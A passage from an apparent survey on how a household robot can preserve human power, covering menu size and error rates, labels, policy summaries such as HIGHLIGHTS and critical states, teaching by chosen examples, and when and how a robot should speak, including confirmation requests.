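With the best number of options, the person gets the behaviour they intended slightly more than (ζ − 1)/ζ of the time, or about half the time when ζ is 2. This holds however rational the person is, because the robot offers a more rational person more options, which brings their success rate back down to about the same level.

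If a person is equally likely to have any of 19 goals, the full menu gives them what they want 53% of the time, compared with 22% for a menu of five, which leaves out 14 of the goals. But the formula counts a wrong choice only as a missed goal. Pressing "tea" and getting coffee is a nuisance, while pressing "lock up" and shutting someone out is worse than having no button. Most people would also consider a panel broken if it did the wrong thing about half the time.

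A designer who agrees can raise ζ. At ζ = 5 the best menu has five options and the person is right 83% of the time. At ζ = 10 the best menu has two options and the person is right 95% of the time. The designer can instead leave ζ alone and offer fewer options, since the curve is fairly flat near its peak. Offering ten options instead of 19 loses 0.15 bits but cuts the error rate from 47% to 31%.

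The best number of options also rises steeply with β, from about 6 when β is 2 to about 54 when β is 4. If a robot offers 19 options because it takes β to be 3 when it is 2, the person gets the right one 29% of the time and has 0.69 bits of power, compared with 1.09 bits if it had offered six. When the robot is unsure how careful the person is, it is safer to offer too few options than too many.

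Mistakes also weaken the case for more buttons in the corridor. For a person with β = 3, the two buttons for rooms 2 and 5 give 1.91 bits, and all six give 1.94. The other four buttons lose nearly all their benefit because neighbouring buttons are so similar that the person often presses the wrong one.

Splitting a long menu into stages can help. In the same model, a person choosing from a single menu of 16 options is right 57% of the time and has 2.39 bits of power. Suppose they instead pick one of four groups and then one of its four options. They choose the right group 82% of the time and then the right option 87% of the time, so they succeed 71% of the time and have 3.02 bits of power. This ignores the delay of a second choice and assumes that they can tell which group contains what they want. The robot could also ask for confirmation before it acts.

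### Short menus in experiments

Proposition 7 assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, which is seldom true. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Everyone saw six possible actions, but the software made only one, two, four or all six of them selectable. The right action was always available. People with a single option were the most accurate, because that option was the right one, but accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six options. Under the formula with β at 3, accuracy would fall from 95% with two options to 80% with six.

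This is probably because the researchers shortened the menus by keeping the wrong actions that people in an earlier study had chosen most often and removing ones that hardly anyone would have picked. The number of tempting mistakes therefore seems to matter more than the number of options. Faas and colleagues also found that people with only one option felt less autonomous and saw the task as less meaningful, and that these effects grew over the ten emergencies. Heitzig and Potham's definition of human power excludes such feelings, except where they affect what people go on to achieve.

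In a larger experiment, people did clearly better when they had fewer options to choose from. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they put out a forest fire one square at a time. An AI program scored the burning squares and blocked those that scored too far below the top one. At the best setting, players did about 30% better than players with a free choice and 2.3% better than the program playing alone. So the players contributed something the program lacked, even though it was much better at the game than they were on their own.

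Everyone in both experiments had the same goal, which the software knew, so the options the software blocked were usually mistakes. At home, an option that is a mistake for one goal may be the only one that serves another. The results support removing options that are bad for every goal on the robot's list, but they do not show how many more a robot should remove when it doesn't know what the person wants.

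### What a label has to convey

Offering buttons does not by itself solve the problem of a policy that is too long to tell, because a label that spelled out a whole policy would be as long as the policy. Heitzig and Potham assume a perfectly rational person who knows how likely each button is to achieve their goal. Work on portfolios often makes the same assumption. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that its main guarantee assumes someone picks the best policy in the set, and it treats the effort of finding that policy separately.

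A label can be much shorter if it only has to help the person choose. With two buttons and six rooms, a complete list of which button is better for which room takes six bits. The clustering procedure already produces this list, because it ends with a group of goals for every button. The robot could label its two buttons "Rooms 1 to 3" and "Rooms 4 to 6". Such labels are short only when the goals in a group share something that people have a word for, and the procedure doesn't ensure this. It groups goals by which policy serves them best, so one button might be best for hanging a picture, feeding the cat and leaving early.

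A label that names goals also leaves out what the robot will do. Someone working in room 1 who reads "Ladder to room 2" can go and meet the robot there, but someone who reads "Rooms 1 to 3" may sit and wait. If there is room, a label that gives both the goals and what the robot will do would serve the person best.

Another weakness is that the analysis assumes the robot considers only the person's power at the moment they choose a button. Pressing a button then binds the robot for the rest of the game. If the person presses the button for room 2 and an hour later needs the ladder in room 6, their chance of getting it is 0.2. People's goals change, so this will happen often. A robot that also considered later power would prefer policies that keep other goals within reach, or would let the person press again. But it could not use the clustering procedure unchanged, because that procedure chooses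 each button's policy by looking only at the goals in that button's group, while how well a policy preserves later options depends on all the goals.

### Commands without agreed meanings

If no label would make sense to the person, they and the machine can establish what the commands mean through use. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) describes an interface that turns a person's signals, such as hand gestures, into actions without being given the signals' meanings or the person's goal. The interface starts with a random translation. The person tries it, the software scores it, and a search algorithm proposes another.

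The score is the mutual information between the person's command and the change from one state to the next. It is high when people use many different commands overall but the command is easy to infer from what happened. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, which lowers the score.

This assumption protects the method from the problem with the miswired drinks machine, where swapping the outcomes ruined attainment but left the information unchanged. On a keyboard with scrambled keys, each key still produces one letter, so a practised typist could control it perfectly. But most people would hesitate and make mistakes, which would lower the score.

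Twelve people tested the method by steering a cursor with a mouse whose movements the software had rotated by an unknown angle. In under half an hour, the interface became much easier to use than random ones. For most people, it settled on either no rotation or an exact reversal, which people also find easy to learn. As with the two labelled buttons, the convention could be arbitrary as long as the person knew it. In a harder test, the first author used hand gestures to play a spacecraft-landing game. After 200 attempts, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed.

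The score can mislead if the designer picks the wrong timescale. In data from an earlier study of the same game, an assistant prevented crashes by overriding many of the player's commands. Scores based on the next moment made players seem to have lost control and fell as results improved, while scores based on the end of each attempt rose with the results. The same problem would arise with a household robot that takes ten minutes to bring a key someone has asked for.

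Heitzig and Potham compare their labelled buttons to this work, since both connect something a person does to something a machine will do. But a person who understands a label can plan with it from the first press, whereas people in the cursor study made up to 300 attempts with interfaces that kept changing. The largest interface that Reddy and colleagues trained had only eight adjustable numbers. Learning by use is practical for a cursor that someone moves all day, but someone who asks for the workshop key once a month would need 25 years to make 300 attempts.

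## Teaching by chosen examples of behaviour

People who live with a robot learn part of its policy by watching it, but this takes a long time because most of what they see is routine. The robot can save them time by choosing what to show. A *policy summary* is a small selection of a robot's behaviour, often a few short video clips, that helps a person predict the rest. It can also show behaviour that no short label describes.

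Researchers choose the examples in two main ways. Some show the moments when the robot's choice of action matters most. Others model how a person generalises from examples, then show the examples that could let that person infer most of the policy. Both groups have mostly tested whether people can judge a machine or predict what it will do, and have seldom measured whether people got more done themselves.

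### Moments when the choice matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state s as

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Q(s, a) is how well the robot expects to do, by its own measure of success, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For Heitzig and Potham's robot, that measure would be long-term human power. A state is important if Q is much lower for the worst action than for the best one.

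The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the policy in simulation and keeps a list of the five most important states so far. It then makes a clip of each state on the final list, including the moments before and after, because a viewer can learn very little from one second of a car's driving.

All five clips might show nearly the same thing, such as the robot taking the key off its hook on five different mornings. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this by comparing each new state with the most similar one already on the list, and replacing the old state only if the new one is more important. A new clip of the key can then replace only another clip of the key, so a clip of smoke in the kitchen stays in the summary.

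Amir and Amir tested the method with three programs that play Pac-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. The programs had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and those with more training played better. Forty people watched summaries of two programs at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of choosing the better program were 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips especially misled people about the best program, apparently because its early moves looked risky.

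In a second experiment, with 48 people, the diverse summaries helped with the hardest choice, between the two weaker programs. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with these summaries as with the basic version.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people choosing between the middle program and the best one did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no surer of their answers. Amir and Amir suggest that someone who sees only a short summary doesn't know what it leaves out. Both experiments tested whether people could pick the better program. Amir and Amir leave it to later studies to test whether people can predict a program's actions or work well with it.

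### Three ways to score a moment

The importance formula has a flaw that Amir and Amir acknowledge. If a robot has many possible actions, the worst one may be something it would never consider. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average instead. They call a state *critical* if

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t$$

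where |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold that the designer sets. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, use a third measure, which they take from other researchers: the best action minus the second best.

The three measures can lead to different choices about which moment to show. In the table, the robot has four actions in each situation, and the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Q for the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
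|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action would knock over a full kettle | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Only fetching the key opens the workshop | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| The key can go to the hall or the garden gate | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |

The original formula ranks the kettle first, although few people need to see the robot leave it alone. The other two measures rank fetching the key first, which is more sensible. But the third measure gives no weight to the choice between the hall and the garden gate, because the robot can do equally well either way. The person still has to know which place to go to, as in the two-door case.

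All three measures score a clip by how much is at stake for the robot's objective, without accounting for what the person expects or is planning. A clip can therefore score highly and still tell the person nothing useful.

Huang and colleagues also define critical states using only the robot's action probabilities. A state is critical if the *entropy* of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty about the action, falls below a threshold. This definition works for a robot trained to act randomly wherever its choice makes little difference, as theirs were. For a robot that always takes its top-rated action, the entropy is zero everywhere, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues found the definition based on Q more reliable even with their own robots.

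### Deciding when to take over

Huang and colleagues tested whether critical states help people decide when to trust a machine and when to take control from it. Their first experiment used the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. They divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand, with at most one error in each set. The sixth group learned only that the program won 95% of the time.

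When a set showed the paddle moving the wrong way, people trusted the program less than one whose critical states were all correct, and were less willing to use it. When a set left out a critical state, which suggested that the program did not recognise it as critical, people's ratings did not fall significantly. A robot therefore cannot count on people to notice what is missing from a summary. Almost half of the people who had seen the program handle both kinds of critical state correctly still said they would take over in such a state.

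The second experiment used two policies that had learned to steer a simulated car along a motorway. The better one crashed about once in 700 time steps and the worse one about once in 640, but the worse one failed in some simple situations that the better one could handle. For each policy, the researchers took the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded moments, sorted them into ten groups by similarity, and picked the most critical moment from each group. One group of the 60 participants saw these ten moments, another group saw random moments, and a third group watched a minute of driving.

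People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The people who had seen the critical states were also less inclined to take over from either policy.

In this study, people looked at pictures of traffic and said what they would do, but nobody had to take the wheel in time. The significant difference also combines answers about seven situations, so people could evidently tell which policy was worse, but they might not have stepped in when it was about to fail.

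### Where two policies differ

Choosing between two good machines is harder, because both may treat the same moments as important and act identically in them. Their summaries then look alike even if the machines differ in many other situations. Amitai and Amir therefore run a simulation under one machine's policy and check at every step what the other's would have done. When the two policies choose different actions, their program lets the second take over for a few steps and records where it ends up. The program then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the first policy.

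The program ranks these disagreements by comparing the states that the two policies reach. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the disagreement scores zero. A disagreement scores highly if both policies rate one car's final position as good and the other's as bad.

Amitai and Amir tested the method with a driving simulator and with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. People picked the better player significantly more often with these joint summaries than with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. In a second test, people described how the machines differed and did no worse with the joint summaries.

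A household usually has one robot, so there may be no second policy to compare. The robot could instead compare its policy with what the person expects it to do, if it has a model of those expectations. It would then show the person the moments when the two differ in a way that matters. This would remove the kettle from the summary, because the person already expects the robot to leave it alone.

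### Examples that reveal what the robot is after

People often predict what someone will do by working out what that person wants. By choosing a few examples that make its aims clear, a robot can help people predict what it will do in situations they have never seen.

Suppose a robot will make a detour to avoid waking someone, but only up to a certain length. The person thinks the limit could be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 minutes, and it is actually 4. When everyone is awake, the robot takes the short route whatever its limit is, so the person learns nothing about the limit from watching it on those mornings. If the person sees the robot make a 3-minute detour, they can rule out 0 and 2. If they then see it refuse a 5-minute detour, they can rule out 6 and 8. That leaves 4, so after two examples the person can predict which detours the robot will make to avoid waking someone.

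Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, apply this idea to a self-driving car. The car's objective is a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars and how sharply it accelerates. The list of weights, θ, determines how it drives. The person starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises it after each example ξ:

$$P(\theta\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\xi_i\mid\theta)$$

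The car first picks the traffic situation in which its behaviour would most increase the probability of the true θ. It then repeatedly adds the situation that would increase that probability most, given those already chosen, up to a total of ten examples.

The result depends on P(ξ | θ), which represents how well a person can judge whether a given θ fits the driving they saw. A perfect reasoner would reject every θ for which that exact path was not the best possible. In this simulator, one example was enough for such a reasoner, because every other θ on the list would have produced a slightly different path. People cannot see such small differences. Huang and colleagues therefore tried several imperfect learners, including one that follows the rule

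$$P(\xi\mid\theta)\propto\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d(\xi_\theta,\xi)\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ξ_θ is the path the car would have taken under θ, d is the distance between the two paths, and τ is how large a difference the person overlooks. Other versions made a θ less likely as d grew, without ruling it out. The researchers also defined d in different ways, by the physical distance between the paths, by the difference in how well they served the objective, or by whether the car used the same manoeuvre in both, such as merging in front of another car or behind it.

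After watching the examples, people saw six new traffic situations. For each, they picked the car's path from four options and said how confident they were; the analysis covers 161 people. Examples chosen for a learner who rules out values of θ by physical distance worked best, and significantly better than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner. Examples chosen for most of the other imperfect learners worked little better than that single example. Physical distance may have worked because people compare what they see, and two paths that serve an objective equally well can look quite different.

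Even the best examples did not significantly beat eight examples from randomly chosen situations. One reason, the researchers found, was that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. They did worse than people who had seen neither manoeuvre. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the method to add examples of any missing manoeuvres. People then did significantly better than with random situations, though only just (p = 0.049, not corrected for the number of comparisons). Covering every manoeuvre with randomly chosen examples was not enough. The number of examples had almost no correlation with how well people did.

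In the detour example, the refusal is therefore worth showing even to someone who guessed the limit from the first clip, because they may otherwise come to believe that the robot always goes round. The experiment measured prediction directly, which is closer to what the person in the hall needs than a rating of trust, but it did not ask anyone to plan around the car.

### When the assumed learner is the wrong one

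A person might predict what the robot will do by recalling similar situations rather than by reasoning about its aims. Suppose someone has seen the robot close the windows when it rains, and today the sun is shining but the garden sprinkler is spraying the house. If they go by the most similar day they remember, they will think of other sunny days and expect the windows to stay open. If they instead reason that the robot's aim is to keep the floor dry, they will expect it to close the windows.

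Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied what happens when a summary suited to one kind of learner is shown to the other kind. They first used computer programs as learners. On the test questions later given to people, programs with the right kind of summary correctly predicted between 67% and 100% of the actions, compared with between 11% and 33% for programs with the wrong kind.

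They then gave the summaries to 147 people. Some predicted which drugs a program would give a simulated HIV patient, based on bar charts of blood tests with made-up names. Others predicted how a program would move across a grid of coloured squares. Each person answered nine questions.

| Task | Summary for learners who compare situations | Summary for learners who infer aims | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
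| Choosing drugs | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Moving on a grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the drug task, 78% of people said they looked for similar charts, and only one person described working out what the treatment was for. The summary designed for comparing situations helped them significantly more. On the grid, 27% described inferring aims, 15% described comparing situations, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made no difference on the grid. People who inferred aims were right 66% of the time, versus 27% for those who compared situations.

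Lage and colleagues suggest that people fall back on comparison when a subject is unfamiliar. This is plausible, since nobody can infer the aim of a treatment from charts they do not understand. But the drug task may exaggerate the benefit of a matching summary, because the researchers chose summaries and questions for which the right match made a large difference to the computer learners. Also, one summary showed twelve separate situations, while the other showed four sequences of three moments each, which gave people fewer distinct cases to compare.

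For a household robot, the low scores matter more than the difference between summaries. Even with the better summary, people got more than half of the drug questions wrong. A robot that assumed people had learned its policy from twelve examples would overestimate how well they could plan around it. It would do better to ask them to predict a few of its actions first, then choose more examples based on their mistakes.

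### Starting from what the person already believes

Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein adapt the examples to the person's current beliefs in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They object that methods based on important states ignore what the person already thinks. They also point out that some earlier methods based on beliefs work only if the robot's true objective is on a fixed list of candidates, and take longer as the list grows. Their own method allows a continuous range of objectives.

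The robot keeps a set of objectives R₁ to Rₙ that the person might believe it has, and scores each possible demonstration by

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\frac{P(a\mid s,R^*)}{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(a\mid s,R_i)}$$

The top line is the probability of action a in state s under the robot's true objective, R\*. The bottom line is the average probability that the person would assign to that action. The score is high when the robot is likely to do something the person does not expect. Each demonstration changes the person's beliefs and therefore the scores, so the robot plans a whole sequence of demonstrations.

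Suppose the robot will bring the key with probability 0.97 and the person thinks the probability is 0.5. The score is 0.97/0.5, or 1.9. If the person already thought it was 0.97, the score would be 1 and the demonstration would add nothing. This improves on a formula that selects important moments whether or not people know about them. But the score ignores the person's goals. If the person thinks the robot is equally likely to water the plants in any of 16 orders, showing its usual order scores 0.97/0.0625, or 15.5, so the robot would demonstrate the watering order before bringing the key.

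Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with three goals and a simulated observer. The observer estimated the robot's objective more accurately with this method than with the others they compared. They have not yet tested it on people, so it is unclear whether it avoids the problem that Lage and colleagues found. The method assumes that people infer aims, which hardly anyone did in the drug task.

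### Several robots at once

Clips work less well for a team of robots, because a person who watches each robot separately has to work out how the robots' actions fit together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises a team's behaviour as a diagram of tasks. An arrow from one task to another means that the first has to come before the second.

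Suppose one robot fetches a key and another clears the hall, and then both help to lift a table. The diagram has an arrow from the key to the table and another from the hall to the table, but none between the key and the hall, because either could come first. A person who reads it can expect the key before the table moves, but should not rely on the hall being clear when the key arrives.

Twenty people answered questions about teams of robots, such as which robots could do a task and whether one task always had to come before another. The new summaries presented the content of the diagrams for the three most common plans as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules. People got 4.25 out of 6 questions right on average with these summaries, compared with 3.1 with a separate chart for each robot. Yet they rated the summaries higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. As with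 the Pac-Man clips, people's opinion of a summary did not reliably reflect how much it helped them.

Three plans may not be enough for a larger team. In the researchers' simulations with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so any three would cover only 3% of the runs. To deal with some of this variety, Boggess and colleagues also let people ask questions. Their program uses many runs to produce each answer, and it separates what must happen from what may happen. An answer might be that task A must be complete before two robots start on task C, and that task B may need to be. A statement of what must happen is useful for planning in a way that a clip of a single run is not. In a second experiment, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with answers that left out the uncertain conditions and merged separate accounts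 of each robot. The researchers suggest that language models could make the answers clearer.

### Chess lessons for four grandmasters

A study of chess players comes closer to measuring people's own success. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person.

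AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. When it plans, it compares the line of play it prefers with lines it rejects. The researchers define a concept as a set of weights v on these numbers that scores the preferred line higher at every step t:

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Where AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, they reverse the inequality. They look for weights that are mostly zero, so that each concept involves as few of the numbers as possible.

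This produces many candidate concepts, some of them useless or already familiar to people. The researchers tested whether a concept was useful by showing positions that illustrate it to another program that lacked it, and kept the concept if that program then played such positions better. To find new concepts, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters and kept those that contained information found only in AlphaZero's. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives an example in which most players would attack the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers say such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught them entirely through positions.

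The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally chose moves in further positions that involved the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted how often the grandmasters' choices agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 positions for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the players got five, three, two and one more positions right. If the teaching had no effect and each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

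All four players had the lessons, so there is no untaught group to compare them with. They might have improved just because they realised the obvious attack was often wrong in these puzzles and started to look for quieter moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped rule this out. Choosing the same move as AlphaZero also doesn't guarantee a win. The plan with the queen takes many moves, and a player who finds the first one may go wrong later. This is why Narayanan and colleagues valued a chess move by what the player was likely to do next.

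World champions are also exceptionally good at finding a pattern in a handful of positions, and the researchers relied on this skill. Most people in a household would probably need more examples, or plainer ones. Their task would also differ, because the grandmasters were learning to choose AlphaZero's moves, while the person in the hall has to predict what the robot will do and choose an action that fits with it. A direct test would show people a summary of a robot's policy, give each of them a different goal, and count how many reached their goal.

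## Deciding when to speak

People can study a summary of a robot's policy whenever they have time, but news about the key is useful only until the person leaves the hall. Listening also takes time and may interrupt something else, so the robot should speak when a message will improve the person's choices enough to justify that, and otherwise stay quiet.

### The price of a message

To apply this rule, the robot has to measure gains and costs in the same unit. It already measures the value of a message in bits of human power. Delay is easy to convert, because the discount γ multiplies C once for every step the person has to wait. A message that delays all of the person's goals by one step therefore lowers their power by

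$$-\zeta\log_2\gamma$$

bits. With ζ at 2 and γ at 0.99, that is 0.029 bits. News of the key is worth 0.35 bits, so it would justify a delay of about 12 steps. News about when the kettle will boil is worth 0.06 bits and would justify only two.

Attention is harder to convert. One way is to assume that an interrupted person reasons less carefully for a while, and to represent this by lowering the rationality parameter β, which Heitzig and Potham allow to vary with the state. Suppose someone knows that the key is coming, and a remark about the plants lowers their β from 5 to 3 just as they decide whether to wait. Their C falls from 0.95 to 0.91, even if the remark takes no time. These values of β are invented, and a real robot would have to find out how much its interruptions disturb the people it lives with.

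### Speaking now or later

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off in teams of machines. In *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2003) consider *decentralised control*, in which several decision-makers, such as robots in different places, share objectives but act separately. They treat sending a message as one more action an agent can choose, and attach a penalty to it. The penalty may reflect limited bandwidth or the risk that a competitor learns something. A household robot runs a similar risk if it calls out that the back door is unlocked.

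The later paper *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004) covers agents whose policies for acting and communicating are worked out by a designer before they start. It shows that if these agents can send each other messages, exchanging what they have observed is enough for the best possible control. A person at home who knew the robot's policy could likewise hear that the groceries had arrived and work out that the key would not come. But the person doesn't know the policy, so the robot also has to tell them what it will do.

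The robot also has to choose when to speak. Suppose it will fetch the key unless groceries arrive before half past eleven, which happens three days in ten. At eleven, it can say only that there is a 0.7 chance it will bring the key. At half past, it will know whether it is bringing the key, and the person will still have time to walk round to the back door. The person initially believes there is a 0.5 chance that the key will come, so without news they will walk round and succeed with probability 0.6. Assume that each message is equivalent to a loss of 0.05 in C.

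| What the robot does | C | Average cost of messages | C minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Speaks only at 11:00 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Speaks only at 11:30, if the key is coming | 0.88 | 0.035 | 0.845 |
| Speaks at 11:00, and again at 11:30 if the key is not coming | 0.88 | 0.065 | 0.815 |

Waiting until half past eleven gives the best result if the person is sure to be in the hall then. But they have no reason to stay, because they already plan to walk round. If there is more than a 12% chance that they will leave early, the robot does better to speak at eleven and correct itself later if necessary. The early message helps mainly by keeping the person in the hall until the robot knows more. After that message, silence at half past eleven means the key is coming, so the person depends on the robot to speak up if it isn't.

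A robot that compares speaking now with never speaking would miss the advantage of waiting. At eleven it would compare 0.65 with 0.60, and speak. Becker, Lesser and Zilberstein explain that researchers often use this shortcut because the exact value of communication is intractable to calculate, but that it can make agents behave poorly. Carlin and Zilberstein (2009), in *Myopic and Non-myopic Communication under Partial Observability*, add that agents using it tend to communicate too much. In the example, speaking at eleven and sending a correction if the news is bad takes 1.3 messages on average, whereas waiting takes 0.7.

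### A robot in a shared kitchen

Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built CommPlan, a system that weighs messages in this way while working beside a person. It controlled a robot arm in a mock kitchen. The person made four sandwiches, carrying ingredients from a pantry to one of two cooking stations and then to a wrapping station. The robot poured juice into four cups, one at each station. The two could not safely use the same station at once, so each needed information about where the other was going.

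The robot could say what it was about to do and where, ask where the person was going, or ask them to make the next sandwich at a particular station. To choose between these messages and silence, CommPlan uses four models:

- The *task model* describes how actions change the kitchen, which has 39,816 possible states. The team loses points for every moment the work takes and for collisions.
- The *model of the person* predicts where they will go next. The researchers trained it on 12 recordings of three people working without any messages, then added by hand how likely a person is to act on each message.
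- The *response model* gives the chance that the person answers a question, which the researchers set at 90%, and the chance that the answer the robot hears is right, also 90%.
- The *cost model* makes a message more expensive if the robot has just spoken.

If t seconds have passed since the last message, the next one costs

$$\text{cost}(t)=\rho_a\,\rho_b^{\,1-t/h}\qquad\text{for } t<h$$

and ρₐ after that. In the kitchen, ρₐ was 1 point, ρ_b was 15 and h was 3 seconds. A second message therefore cost 15 points if it followed at once, about 4 points after a second and a half, and 1 point after three seconds. The robot also lost points if it announced an action and didn't carry it out, which made its announcements closer to promises than forecasts.

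Every 0.3 seconds, CommPlan estimates how likely the person is to be heading for each station. It then simulates what might follow from each movement or message the robot could choose, and picks the one with the highest expected point total. Because the simulations include later messages, the robot can hold back a remark until it is more useful. In one recorded session, the robot began by asking the person to make a sandwich at the second station, because it predicted that their paths would cross. It did not repeat the request, and it stayed quiet later when its estimate of where the person was going was fairly certain. It also made a mistake, announcing twice that it would fill the fourth cup.

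Fifteen people worked with three versions of the robot. One never spoke. Another followed rules the researchers had written. For example, it asked where the person was going if no destination seemed at least 35% likely, and it announced each new activity. The third used CommPlan.

| Version | Points | Time to finish | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 seconds | 0 |
| Written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 seconds | 4.4 |
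| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 seconds | 5.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than both the silent robot and the robot with written rules. The differences in time could have been due to chance (p = 0.11), and people's ratings of the robots did not differ significantly. The robot with rules scored no better than the silent one, so talking did not help by itself. CommPlan sent one more message on average than the robot with rules, so it did not succeed by talking less. But CommPlan also planned its movements and messages together, whereas the robot with rules planned its movements as if it could not speak. Part of the difference may come from better movements rather than better-chosen messages.

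The points in the table measure the work without subtracting for the burden of messages, so the experiment shows that the messages helped the work but not that they were worth the interruption. Unhelkar and colleagues set a value for this burden by hand, call measuring it an under-explored problem, and found suitable values harder to choose as the number of possible messages grew. Their robot also had only one goal, to finish the meals quickly and safely.

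### Saying the most informative part first

A person may walk off or stop listening before the robot has finished, so the order of its sentences matters too. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, compare three orders in which a robot could describe its plan. It could start with the first action, start with the last, or start with the actions that best distinguish its plan from others the person thinks possible. They score a set of actions o by

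$$\text{score}(o)=\log P(o\mid\pi_R)-\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[P(o\mid\pi)]$$

where π_R is the robot's actual plan. The second term averages over all the plans that the person considers possible. An action that belongs to most of those plans scores low, and one that belongs only to the robot's plan scores high. An action that is not in the robot's plan at all scores minus infinity, so the method never picks a false statement.

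Suppose the person thinks the robot is on one of four errands, all equally likely and equally long. Every errand begins with going downstairs, so "I will go downstairs" gives the person no information and scores zero, though a robot describing its plan from the beginning would say it first. Only one errand involves the workshop key, so "I will take the workshop key" scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

Ten people tried the three orders in 12 simulated warehouse scenes. In each scene, a robot planned to pick up two objects and leave by one of three doors. Sentences about its plan appeared one at a time, and after each one people chose between three possible goals or said they didn't know. A typical plan had about nine actions. With the most informative actions first, people named the right goal 85% of the time after a fifth of the plan, or about two sentences. In reverse order they needed half the plan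 to do as well, and in normal order almost all of it. People recognised the goal significantly earlier with the informative order than with either other order.

The reverse order did fairly well because a plan usually achieves its goal near the end. On standard planning problems, the reverse order was as informative as the chosen order for the first tenth of the actions. A robot without a good model of what the person expects could therefore start with the result, then explain the steps.

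The person in the hall needs to recognise the robot's goal, but also to know when the key will arrive. Like other measures of information, the score can also be higher for news that the person cannot use. A robot could instead start with the sentence that adds most to the person's power.

### Asking for confirmation

Sometimes the robot should speak because the person may have made a mistake. In Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 8, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives an order. The robot can act at once or first ask the person to confirm the order one or more times. At each step the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε. If all the answers agree, the robot obeys. Otherwise, the person and the robot start again.

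Let k be the number of matching answers the robot requires, including the original order. The person gets all k right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ and all k wrong with probability εᵏ. Otherwise they have to start again, which happens with probability

$$q_k=1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k$$

Adding up the chances of success in the first round, the second and so on, with a discount of γ for every step, gives

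$$C=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k q_k}$$

Suppose the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and γ = 0.99. If the robot acts at once, C = 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. With one confirmation, the person is right both times with probability 0.81 and has to start again with probability 0.18, so C = 0.794/0.824 = 0.964.

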